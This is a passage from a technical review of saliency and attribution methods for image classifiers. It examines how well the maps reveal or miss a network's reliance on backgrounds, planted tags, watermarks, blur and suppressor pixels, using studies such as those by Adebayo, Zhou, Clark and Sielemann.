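whatever is behind the object. Spill of this kind would also keep the share stable between backgrounds, because the object keeps its size and position. It can't be the whole explanation for Guided Backpropagation, which works at the level of pixels.

The result depends heavily on the method. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would give the same black background an attribution of exactly zero. Neither figure measures how much the background affected the score.

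Adhikari and Mopuri also compared objects that filled 30 to 50% of the picture with objects that filled less than 20%. The background shares were similar, which they take as a sign that object size doesn't predict how much a network depends on the background. But this assumes that the share measures dependence, which is in doubt. A better test would compare how much accuracy the network loses on large and small objects when the background changes.

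### Traffic signs in matching and random surroundings

In photographs, it is hard to control how strongly a background is associated with a label. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, avoided this problem by rendering six sets of pictures of German traffic signs. The signs fell into 82 classes, and each set had 41,000 training pictures and 49,200 test pictures. In three sets, every sign stood where the traffic code makes it likely, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside or a warning about children in a town. In the other three, the surroundings were random. Within each group of three, the camera faced the sign directly in one set, varied moderately in angle in another and varied a lot in the third.

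They trained three networks on each set and made maps with Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that samples combinations of patches. They measured the object share, which is the fraction of positive attribution that falls on the sign. A network trained with matching surroundings can learn to use them, so its object share should be lower. These are the averages over 16,400 test pictures for the networks trained with a camera directly in front of the sign:

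| Network | Kernel SHAP, random surroundings | Kernel SHAP, matching surroundings | Grad-CAM, random surroundings | Grad-CAM, matching surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 65.9% | 63.3% | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 63.7% | 61.9% | 81.5% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.2% | 73.1% | 91.9% | 90.4% |

Across all camera settings, the share moved in the expected direction in 15 of 18 comparisons. With Kernel SHAP it never moved by more than 2.6 points. Most of these differences are larger than the sampling error because there were so many pictures, but nobody could see a difference of that size on a single map.

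A small shift in the maps may be accurate here, if the network hardly used the background. After 100 rounds of training with matching surroundings, ConvNeXt-Small classified 99.89% of signs correctly in matching surroundings and 99.80% in random ones. The version trained with random surroundings scored 99.88% and 99.83%. Learning the association therefore increased the drop in accuracy by only about 0.04 points, or some 20 pictures out of 49,200. But accuracy this close to 100% could hide larger changes in the network's scores, so these results can't show whether the maps left anything out.

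These results show that the size of a shift in the map is a poor predictor of how much the network's behaviour changes. Grad-CAM's object share fell by almost 13 points for ConvNeXt-Tiny and rose by 4 points for ConvNeXt-Small, yet the association changed each network's accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The two methods also rank these networks differently by how much they attend to the sign.

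The sign itself may also have carried some information about its surroundings. The renderer used each scene as the light source, and 13 of the 70 urban scenes were at night, compared with 4 of the 70 natural ones. A network could learn something about the location from the light on the sign, and this would appear in the map as attribution to the object.

### Why a high background share can be harmless

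The variety of sign shapes affected the maps more than the surroundings did. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of a single shape, the Kernel SHAP object share was 3 to 8 points higher than for networks trained on all the signs. Their explanation is that when shapes vary, a network can rule out many classes by recognising a triangle or a circle, which requires finding where the sign ends and the background begins. The single-shape networks also had only 25 classes to distinguish instead of 82, which may account for some of the difference.

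A saliency method may credit both sides of an edge, because an edge is a contrast between them. Suppose a classifier measures the edge of a sign by subtracting the brightness of a sky pixel, 0.2, from that of a sign pixel, 0.9, to get 0.7. Changing either pixel changes the result by the same amount, so a gradient map with absolute values makes the two pixels equally bright, and the background share is 50%. Yet replacing the sky with grass of brightness 0.3 only lowers the result to 0.6. The classifier needs the background to look different from the sign, but the kind of background hardly matters.

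A high background share can also arise because the background helps classification. Networks trained with matching surroundings did slightly better than the others when the test signs also stood in matching surroundings, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, according to a permutation test. Using the surroundings is an advantage for a car on roads where the traffic code holds, but it becomes a problem if someone puts up a sign in an unusual place. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that whether attention to the background is desirable depends on what the classifier is for.

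### Digits tied to textures

The traffic sign study controlled the association between sign and surroundings, but its networks made little use of it. In *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) created a much stronger association and knew which part of the picture carried it. They used segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of the whole picture, so the results may not carry over fully to classifiers.

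Hoyer and colleagues used pictures of a handwritten digit on a background with one texture in the upper half and another in the lower half. In each biased dataset, one digit always came with a particular texture, which could be in either half. Other digits never had this texture in the strong version of the dataset, but sometimes did in the weak version. Before looking at any maps, the researchers tested the networks on pictures without the association. The networks became clearly worse at marking the biased digit, so they had learned to use the texture.

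A good map should therefore put its background attribution in the half with that texture. Guessing would put 50% there. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of integrated gradients all did about as well as guessing, whether the association was strong or weak. Grid saliency, the method Hoyer and colleagues propose, put more than 90% in the correct half.

Grid saliency starts by keeping the object and painting the rest of the picture in one plain colour. It then looks for the smallest part of the background that has to come back for the network to be as confident as before. If M marks the restored part, s(x) is the score in the original picture and s(x_M) is the score after restoring M, the method minimises

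λ × Σ Mᵢ + average of max(s(x) − s(x_M), 0) over the object's pixels

The first term penalizes restoring background, and the second penalizes leaving the score below its original value. If the object alone is enough to reach that value, the map stays empty.

The gradient maps failed because gradients respond strongly to fine patterns. Whichever half had the busier texture tended to be brighter, even if the network had learned nothing about that texture, and for some textures the wrong half was brighter. This agrees with Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour's proof about rapid oscillations. The maps marked the background but in the wrong places, so a reader would have seen attribution there without learning which texture mattered.

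Integrated gradients did better at detecting that a bias existed. It gave biased digits a high background attribution about as reliably as grid saliency did, but it also gave unbiased digits a fair amount, which makes it hard to choose a threshold for flagging a bias. The comparison is somewhat unfair to standard integrated gradients, because Hoyer and colleagues averaged the gradients along the fade from black without multiplying them by the pixel values, and ignored the signs. Their attributions therefore don't add up to the change in the score.

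Grid saliency can also miss relevant patches because of its formula. If restoring a patch raises the score by less than the penalty for restoring it, the map omits the patch. If either of two patches is enough on its own, the solution with the lowest penalty restores only one of them. In practice the maps tended to include more than the network needed, so the second problem may be rare.

The method also shows only what supports a label. When Hoyer and colleagues tied a texture to the digit 9, the networks got worse at recognising 4s on unbiased pictures, presumably because the texture behind a 4 now counted as evidence for a 9. The maps did not show this effect. Grad-CAM has the same limitation because its ReLU removes evidence against a label.

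Hoyer and colleagues applied grid saliency to a photograph of a cow that a network had labelled "horse". The map marked part of the surroundings, and the label changed to "cow" when they removed the context. Judging a single decision requires this comparison between the map and the background's effect on the same picture, but one example can't show how often the two agree.

### Changing the map through training

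If a map reflects how a classifier uses the background, training that moves the map onto the object should also make the classifier depend less on the background. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* with pictures of clothes pasted onto photographs. They gave each type of clothing a cue that predicted it during training: a coloured square in the corner, a certain kind of background or a colour cast over the whole picture. At test time they assigned the cues at random.

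Dembinsky and colleagues trained some networks with either a penalty for attribution outside the object or a reward for maps that matched its outline. The share of the map on the object rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on pictures with random cues rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies that showed only the object raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. They chose the strength of each kind of training by its accuracy on pictures with random cues, so the 1.6 points are probably an overestimate.

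Unlike ordinary classifiers, these networks were trained to produce tidy maps. The experiment still shows that a map can move towards the object without a matching change in what the classifier uses. So when a developer reports that a new version of a classifier has cleaner maps, users can't be sure that it relies less on the background.

*Saliency-R1* (2026) reports a case in which a model's saliency maps and behaviour changed together. A vision-language model was rewarded during training for maps that matched the relevant part of the picture. It then lost less accuracy than the original model when the background was noisy, and more when the object was noisy. So training on maps can change what a model relies on, but we can't tell from the map alone whether it has.

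Comparisons of existing classifiers also gave mixed results. Moayeri and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps didn't reveal which models were more sensitive to the background, but were more useful for finding differences between classes. When they sorted pictures by how much the map favoured the object, the maps that favoured it least marked water behind ships and branches around birds. For both classes, noise on the background often harmed classification more than noise on the object. Sorting many maps can therefore reveal background cues.

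### Comparing share and effect on single images

These studies show that the background share depends heavily on the method, the object's outline and the task, so a low share is weak evidence that the background had little effect. They don't establish how often a map leaves out a background that mattered. The ImageNet-9 experiment measured stable shares, but on pictures chosen for their stable labels. The traffic sign networks had little background dependence to leave out, and the gradient maps of the digits were bright in the wrong half, which should have been dark.

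To test for omission, researchers need two numbers for each picture: the background share of its original map and its background effect over a fixed set of replacement backgrounds. They could then see whether pictures with a larger effect also have a larger share. The map and the effect should concern the same class score, and positive and negative attributions should stay separate. Pasting each object back onto its own surroundings, as Li did, would show how much of the effect comes from pasting. As another control, *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs ImageNet-9 pictures that show the same object in the same place on two backgrounds, then repeats the comparison with the background removed to see whether the result depends on the particular replacement.

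Each effect needs enough replacement backgrounds, because random error weakens a correlation. If the true effects vary between pictures with a standard deviation of d, and each measured effect has a standard error of e, the expected correlation is roughly

true correlation × √(d² / (d² + e²))

In the earlier horse example, five backgrounds gave a standard error of about 0.3. With d = 0.5, a perfect correlation would then be measured as 0.86. Using 50 backgrounds would reduce the standard error to 0.1, and the same correlation would be measured as 0.98.

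A high correlation wouldn't be enough to show that the maps are reliable. Suppose three pictures have background effects of −0.5, −1 and −1.5, and background shares of 2%, 4% and 6%. The shares rank the pictures perfectly by size of effect, but all three maps look as if the background hardly mattered. Researchers should therefore also count the pictures with a large effect and a small share, using limits set in advance. A reader of a single map needs this count because it gives the risk that a dark background is misleading.

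Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find. The closest is probably the study by You, which measured how swapping the backgrounds of 768 objects affected 32 models and compared several scores with the models' behaviour. One test took pictures on which the swap had almost no effect and tried to predict which would be affected by other background changes, such as blur or shuffled patches. A score based on SmoothGrad had an AUC of 0.635, where guessing gives 0.5. You's own method, which tracks how the model responds as two versions of a picture gradually appear, reached 0.878.

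You also divided ImageNet photographs into 16 patches and compared each patch's attribution with the effect of deleting it. The average rank correlation within a picture was 0.34 for DeepLIFT, 0.24 for integrated gradients with 32 steps and 0.18 for RISE, which hides random parts of the picture. Kernel SHAP reached 0.45, but it had the advantage of using the same kind of deletion as the test. These correlations cover objects as well as backgrounds, and deleting one patch is a smaller change than replacing a whole scene. Even so, they are low enough that a patch's brightness on the saliency map is a poor guide to the effect of deleting it.

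## Planted artefacts: what maps reveal, miss and wrongly flag

Nobody knows everything that a network trained on ordinary photographs uses to classify them, so a map that looks wrong may be right. To get around this, researchers plant an artefact, such as a tag or a watermark, in the training pictures so that it predicts one class. They train one network on these pictures and another for which the artefact predicts nothing. After checking that only the first network relies on the artefact, they compare the maps. A good method should mark the artefact for the first network but not for the second.

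### Certifying that a network relies on the artefact

Adebayo and colleagues used this design in the 2022 study that gave the example of the hospital tag. Their networks sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The planted artefacts were a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The researchers paired each artefact with a single class, such as hands of children before puberty.

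To measure reliance, they took pictures that didn't contain the artefact and that the network did not assign to the artefact's class. They then added the artefact and counted how many pictures changed to that class:

spurious score = pictures that move into the class / pictures tested

A network counted as "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and as "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts. With 200 test pictures, the tag would have to change a spurious network's prediction on more than 170 of them, and a normal network's on fewer than 20.

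This tests the network's behaviour directly, but it has limits. A score of 0.9 shows that the tag can override the hand, but the network may still use the hand when both point to the same class. If the score is 0, the tag never moves a picture into the class, though it may still change the class scores.

### Tags and blur

Adebayo and colleagues made maps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They compared the maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

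The table shows how closely the maps of tagged pictures resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag.

| Method | Hands, faulty | Hands, sound | Knees, faulty | Knees, sound | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
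| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The faulty networks' maps marked the tag, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps can confirm reliance on a visible artefact if the reader already suspects it. But the sound networks' maps marked the tag almost as much. For dogs, the sound network's plain gradient maps were closer to the ideal than the faulty network's. A bright tag on a single map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the tag.

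Some of these false alarms may be less serious than they look. The tag may have changed the sound network's scores without changing its labels, in which case the map was partly right. SSIM also counts matching dark areas as similarity, so any mostly dark map will score as somewhat similar to an ideal map that is dark except for a small tag.

The maps did much worse on blur. Even when networks relied on the blurred background, the maps' similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks and four methods. This is the most direct evidence so far that a map can miss a background feature that decides the label.

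This evidence isn't conclusive. The ideal map marks the whole background, but a network might recognise the blur from a small part of it, and an accurate map would then mark only that part. An appendix table for the hand X-rays also lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

### When only the artefact predicts the label

A map that marks only the artefact is correct only if the network uses nothing else. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that an earlier experiment had not ensured this. Its networks learned to distinguish dogs from birds in images where the background always matched the class, and the researchers had assumed that a correct map would mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that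 it was highly accurate given the animal alone, the background alone or both.

They collected 1,000 training photographs for each of several easily confused bird species and replaced the labels with positive or negative ones chosen by coin flip, so the bird in the picture was no help in predicting the label. They then altered every picture with a positive label by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. A network that ignores the alteration will, on average, get no more than 50% right, so one that gets 95% right must be using it.

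Of the 100 trained networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. In these, almost all the attribution should have fallen on the altered region, but none of the five methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the attribution there when the region covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for a random map.

The maps were often better at marking a watermark than the empty place where one could have been, even though the empty place was the reason for a negative label. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects watermarks and defaults to "negative" when it finds none. LIME works by hiding patches of the image, which can easily remove a watermark but is unlikely to create one. A map may therefore show nothing in the background even when the decision depends on something missing from it.

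In another test, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability r and flipped it otherwise, so the bird could predict the label with an accuracy of at most r. Suppose r is 0.7 and the network is always right. If the artefact comes first, it raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, and if it comes after the bird, it adds at least 30 points. Its average contribution is therefore at least 40 points. The bird adds at most 20 points if it comes first and none if it comes second, for an average of 10. By the Shapley rule, the artefact should get at least 80% of the credit, and in general at least

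1.5 − r

SHAP attributed less to the watermark as r rose, as it should. Plain gradients also followed the predicted range, but only on pictures that contained the watermark. Neither method showed this pattern for the other artefacts, even though SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values.

Comparing attribution with accuracy during training gave a similar result. As a network improves on coin-flip labels, it must rely increasingly on the artefact, but only SHAP with watermarks showed a consistent rise in attribution to it. The trend was slight or noisy for the other combinations of method and artefact.

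### Can a clean picture give the fault away?

Someone inspecting a classifier may not know which artefact to look for and may have no pictures that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this situation by comparing a faulty network's maps with a sound network's maps of the same clean pictures. They called the similarity between the maps the "cause-for-concern measure". If the maps look alike, an inspector can't detect the fault from them.

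Maps from networks trained with the tag had a similarity to maps from sound networks of 0.64 to 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 with the other three methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown tag. Their figures support this for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps also barely changed when researchers scrambled a network's weights. But 0.32 to 0.42 is weak similarity on Adebayo and colleagues' scale, so the other methods' maps differed between the faulty and sound networks.

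The low values don't show that the other methods' maps contain a warning a person could use, either. Two sound networks trained from different random starting weights may also produce quite different maps. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind, so they could have measured this, but their tables don't include the comparison. An inspector also usually has only one network and nothing to compare its maps with.

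Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticise the cause-for-concern measure in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They created ideal maps that marked the artefact for a faulty network and the object for a sound one, and compared them with maps of pure noise. The ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996, so the measure failed to distinguish them.

Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, report that the SSIM of two random images is below 0.001. The formula may explain the conflict. For two maps with the same average brightness, SSIM is roughly

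(2σ_xy + c) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + c)

where σ_x² and σ_y² are the variances of the maps and σ_xy is their covariance. The constant c keeps the result stable and is usually 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Unrelated maps have a covariance near 0. If their values have a standard deviation of 0.3, the result is 0.005, but if the maps are very faint, with a standard deviation of 0.001, it is 0.998. The same pair of maps can therefore count as unrelated or nearly identical depending on their scale.

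Cardozo and colleagues proposed replacing the human inspector with a second classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple computer-generated shapes. They used maps from 70 of each to train the second classifier to tell faulty networks from sound ones, then tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

With integrated gradients, the inspecting classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time on one dataset and 99 to 100% on the other. On the second dataset, it was almost always right even for clean pictures of classes unrelated to the artefact. People could see no obvious sign of the fault in those maps.

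Cardozo and colleagues conclude that maps contain a lot of information about unknown artefacts, in forms that people often can't see. But the artefact was only partly unknown, because the inspecting classifier had learned from the maps of 70 networks with that fault. Someone who could assemble such a collection would already know what to test for. The shapes were also far simpler than photographs. The result is compatible with Adebayo and colleagues' main claim that people who don't know about an artefact can't find it by looking at maps.

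### What people concluded from the maps

Adebayo and colleagues tested that claim with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw SmoothGrad maps, and a control group saw only the classifier's predictions. Others saw the most influential training pictures or the results of TCAV, a method that tests how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user chooses. One group had been told about possible spurious signals and the other hadn't. These are the median ratings:

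| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

TCAV was the only explanation that led participants to reject the faulty model, and it did so only when they had also been warned. SmoothGrad maps made participants more hesitant even without a warning. These participants gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group, and the study marks this condition as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a model with that rating might still go into use.

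This seems to conflict with the wolf experiment, in which LIME's explanations reduced trust in a bad classifier. But nearly half the students in that experiment had suspected the snow beforehand. The two studies are consistent if maps mainly help people confirm a suspicion. A general warning may not be enough, though, because SmoothGrad's median for the faulty model was 3 with or without one.

Other experiments have found modest benefits. Adebayo and colleagues cite one in which LRP maps helped people understand a classifier but did little to help them predict its output on new pictures. In another, attribution maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training pictures.

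### A watermark with three different histories

A false alarm on a tag could mean that the network responds to the tag or that the method marks anything like it. Clark and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a pale, translucent watermark near the top of the picture. They trained networks on three versions of the data:

- Tied: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
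- Balanced: half of each had it.
- Absent: no training picture had it.

The networks trained on tied data learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on new pictures with the same association, but fell to 0.79 on balanced pictures and 0.86 on pictures without a watermark. The networks trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then made maps of every test picture with and without the watermark. They measured the relative importance of the watermark (RIW), which is the average absolute attribution of a watermark pixel divided by the average over the whole picture. The watermark covered 12% of the picture, so an RIW of 2 means the watermark got 24% of the attribution. The table shows the averages for watermarked cats.

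| Method | Tied | Balanced | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Deconvolution is an earlier method related to Guided Backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP combines ideas from SHAP and integrated gradients. Without the watermark, the same area of the cat pictures had an RIW of 0.99 to 1.24. Every method therefore highlighted the watermark, regardless of what the network had learned about it, and the highest values came from networks trained without watermarked images.

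Across all three kinds of network, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67% of the variation in RIW. Whether the watermark had been tied or balanced during training explained only 2 to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that these maps mostly reflect what stands out in the picture rather than what the network has learned.

The 2 to 3% figure understates the effect of training on watermarked cats, the most relevant pictures, because it pools pictures with and without a watermark, and the difference between those two groups accounts for most of the variation. Using the published averages and standard errors, we can roughly estimate the figure for watermarked cats alone at about 11% for integrated gradients and 19% for LRP's αβ rule. With integrated gradients, if we drew one map of a watermarked cat at random from each kind of network, the tied network's map would have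 the higher RIW about seven times in ten, which is far too unreliable for judging a single map.

#### An edge filter

For comparison, Clark and colleagues applied an edge filter to the pictures. At each pixel, it adds the four neighbouring values and subtracts four times the pixel's own value, so it gives 0 in a uniform area and a large number at an edge. The filter uses no information about cats, dogs or the network, yet its RIW for watermarked cats was 1.79, within the range of the attribution methods. The raw pixel values had an RIW of 1.40.

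The resemblance between saliency maps and the output of an edge filter shows that a map can appear to reveal something about the network even when a filter that doesn't use the network would mark the same parts of the image. It doesn't prove that the maps are independent of the network, because image networks also respond to edges.

#### Inverted colours

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colours encoded in reverse, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the new networks were about as accurate as before. But the pale watermark now consisted of low numbers instead of high ones.

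With Gradient SHAP and LRP's ε rule, adding the watermark now lowered the area's attribution instead of raising it. Integrated gradients did the same for the tied and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP's αβ rule still gave the watermark more attribution.

The same thing happened to the toy classifier's reversed meadow with a baseline of zero. A pale watermark is far from zero in the usual encoding but close to zero when the encoding is reversed. The map's reversal is therefore a predictable effect of the baseline, but someone who doesn't know the encoding could draw opposite conclusions from the same picture.

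#### Lightness

In a second study, Clark and colleagues used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole pictures. To train the tied networks, they darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. These networks had an AUC of 0.97 on pictures with the same association but only 0.64 on balanced ones, so they relied heavily on lightness.

The networks received each pixel as separate values for hue, lightness and saturation, so the attribution to lightness could be measured. For every method except Deconvolution, lightness got more attribution in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network was trained. Yet darkening was as informative as brightening for the tied networks.

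Deconvolution worked as hoped on lightness, giving it extra attribution in both darkened and brightened pictures for the tied networks and showing no noticeable difference for the others. But in the watermark study it barely distinguished the tied networks from the balanced ones on pictures of cats, so its success with one artefact didn't carry over to the other.

Even an accurate map with a single value per pixel couldn't identify lightness as the cue, because lightness is spread evenly over the picture and has no particular location.

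### Suppressors and faithful highlights

The main objection to calling these highlights false alarms is that a network may use a watermark even when it carries no information about the label. The watermark was translucent and could cover part of the animal, so a network trained on balanced data might use the watermark's pixels to work out what the fur underneath looks like. The watermark would then be a suppressor, like the background pixel that recorded only the lighting in the two-pixel example, and a map that highlighted it would be faithful to the network.

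Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how large such attributions can be when the two pixels share only part of their noise. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the object pixel and the background pixel, and c is the correlation between the two noises, the best linear classifier gives the pixels weights in the ratio

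w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

With c = 0.8 and equally strong noise in both pixels, the background pixel's weight is 80% as large as the object pixel's. If the noise in the background pixel is a fifth as strong as in the object pixel, its weight is four times the object pixel's, because the classifier has to amplify the background noise before subtracting it. A plain gradient map then shows the uninformative background pixel four times as bright as the object pixel.

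The usual faithfulness test removes features and measures the loss of accuracy. Dropping the background pixel raises the average squared error by w₁² × c² × s₁², so under this test the pixel is also important and flagging it isn't a mistake. Wilming and colleagues see this as a flaw in the test, because they define a feature as important only if it is associated with the label.

A method called Pattern meets their definition. It uses the covariance between each pixel and the classifier's score over many pictures. For the background pixel this is

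w₁ × c × s₁ × s₂ + w₂ × s₂² = 0

The zero correctly shows that the pixel carries no information about the label. But changing that pixel alone would change the score, so Pattern leaves out part of what produced the decision. The better answer depends on whether the reader wants to learn about the world or this classifier.

When a map highlights a suppressor, it correctly shows that the background affected the decision, but it becomes a false alarm if the reader takes it as proof of a shortcut. Wilming and colleagues note that attribution methods don't distinguish suppressors from features with a spurious link to the label. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" a network that uses a watermark only to remove noise could make it less accurate for no benefit. Haufe and colleagues add that these methods can't settle causal questions, and that changing a suppressor in the real world may have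 no effect on the thing the classifier predicts.

The objection may also apply to the networks that had never seen a watermark. Their AUC fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 when half the pictures had one. The watermark evidently affected their output, so it was correct for their maps to give it some attribution. Clark and colleagues compared the maps with the networks' training histories. To separate faithful highlights from false alarms, they would have needed to compare each map with the change in the score when the watermark was removed.

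The objection doesn't fully explain the results, though. The tied networks used the watermark as a clue to the label and the balanced ones had no reason to, yet integrated gradients gave it an RIW of 1.89 for the tied networks and 1.72 for the balanced ones. This could be partly because Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which makes contributions that would have cancelled out add up, as with the fence in the meadow. Signed totals might have separated the two kinds of network better.

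Clark and colleagues tested five attribution methods, at their default settings, on one type of small convolutional network. They did not test Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME or vision transformers. Grad-CAM doesn't multiply by pixel values, so the inverted-colour result may not apply to it. Its poor results in Zhou and colleagues' study are still a reason for caution.

Other researchers have built test pictures to study suppressors under tighter control. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) uses shapes made of four squares on noisy backgrounds and includes tasks that a linear classifier can't solve. In one version the noise is smoothed, so background pixels share noise with the shape and become suppressors. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses these pictures, along with brain scans containing artificial lesions, to study ways to reduce attribution to suppressors.

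### How one cause can produce both errors

If maps favour whatever is conspicuous, the same tendency can cause false alarms and omissions. Suppose a map shows the absolute value of each pixel multiplied by its weight, and the score is the sum of the signed products:

| | Watermark | Dark lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | 100 | 100 |
| Pixel value | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight | +0.1 for half, −0.1 for half | +0.5 |
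| Brightness of each pixel on the map | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Total contribution to the score | 0 | 5 |

Setting all the watermark's pixels to 0 would leave the classifier's score unchanged, while setting the lawn's pixels to 0 would lower it by 5 points. But the watermark is almost twice as bright as the lawn on this map, so a reader would suspect the watermark and overlook the lawn.

The experiments partly fit this explanation. Tags and watermarks have sharp edges, and maps marked them even for networks that didn't use them. Blurring removes edges, and in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, the maps mostly failed to mark a blurred background that the networks did use. Clark and colleagues suspect that some apparent successes in medicine have the same cause, because brain lesions often stand out from the tissue around them. A method that favours conspicuous areas would mark such a lesion whether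 or not the network used it.

Zhou and colleagues made the same kind of artefact more or less visible, for example by changing the size of the watermark's lettering, and trained networks that had to use it. Attribution rose consistently with visibility only for SHAP with watermarks, which suggests that visibility was not the main influence. One possible reason attribution did not rise consistently in the other cases is that a network has to respond more strongly to a faint artefact, which makes the gradients there steeper.

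Clark and colleagues suggest that future experiments vary conspicuousness and informativeness separately. For backgrounds, this would mean planting a bright tag and a faint texture, adjusting the training until replacing either one changes the class score by the same amount, and then comparing the attribution each receives.

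## Other ways to find background features that a map does not show

In the experiments with planted artefacts, the researchers knew which tag or watermark to look for. Someone inspecting an ordinary classifier usually doesn't know what to look for, and checking saliency maps one by one is a poor way to find out. Other methods examine many maps at once, the network's internal units, the training pictures, or generated pictures. Which method is worth the effort depends on what the investigator doesn't know.

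### Plenty of maps but no pattern

Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered that their network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding only after a program had sorted its maps into groups. The program, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), saves an investigator from going through thousands of maps by hand. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how it works:

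1. Make an LRP map for every picture and, usually, shrink the maps to a coarser grid.
2. Calculate how similar each map hᵢ is to its nearest neighbours hⱼ, using sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²). All other similarities count as 0.
3. Treat the similarities as links between maps, and form the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S. Here S holds the similarities and D each map's total. The first few eigenvectors of L give every map a short list of coordinates, which are close together for maps with many strong links.
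4. Run an ordinary clustering program on the coordinates and look at a few maps from each group.

Delzer and Bender tried this on handwritten digits after colouring half the zeros red and leaving all other digits white. The maps of the zeros formed two clear groups. In one group, the network had recognised the zeros by colour, and in the other by shape.

SpRAy can also sort attributions from the network's inner layers, which people can't read as pictures. This helps separate cues that cover the same pixels, such as a background texture and a colour cast, because they may activate different units.

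When SpRAy compares ordinary maps, the position of a cue matters more than what it is. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, expect it to split images with the same watermark into several groups if the watermark's position varies. The similarity formula supports this. If two maps differ only in the position of a watermark, which has an attribution of 1 in four cells at the top left of one map and the bottom right of the other, the squared distance between them is 8. The squared distance from each to an otherwise identical map without a watermark is only 4. With σ = 2, the two watermarked maps have a similarity of 0.37 to each other and 0.61 to the map without a watermark.

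Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy also struggled with groups of very uneven size and with complex cues. They used it to label pictures by whether they contained a cue, in sets of 1,000 where the cue matched the class 98% of the time and each combination that broke the pattern had only 8 training pictures. In photographs sorted by hair colour, one complex cue was the person's gender, which involves beards, chins and make-up rather than a single spot. If nearly every picture of a class contains the cue, the maps for that class may also form one large group in which nothing stands out.

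Hinns and Martens group attributions by name instead of position. In their segment attribution tables, a segmentation program outlines parts such as "mane", "hooves" or "watermark" in each picture. They then average the attributions within each part:

ā = Σ Mᵢ × aᵢ / Σ Mᵢ

where Mᵢ is 1 inside the part and 0 elsewhere. They ignore the sign of this average, rank the parts in each picture and average the ranks over many pictures.

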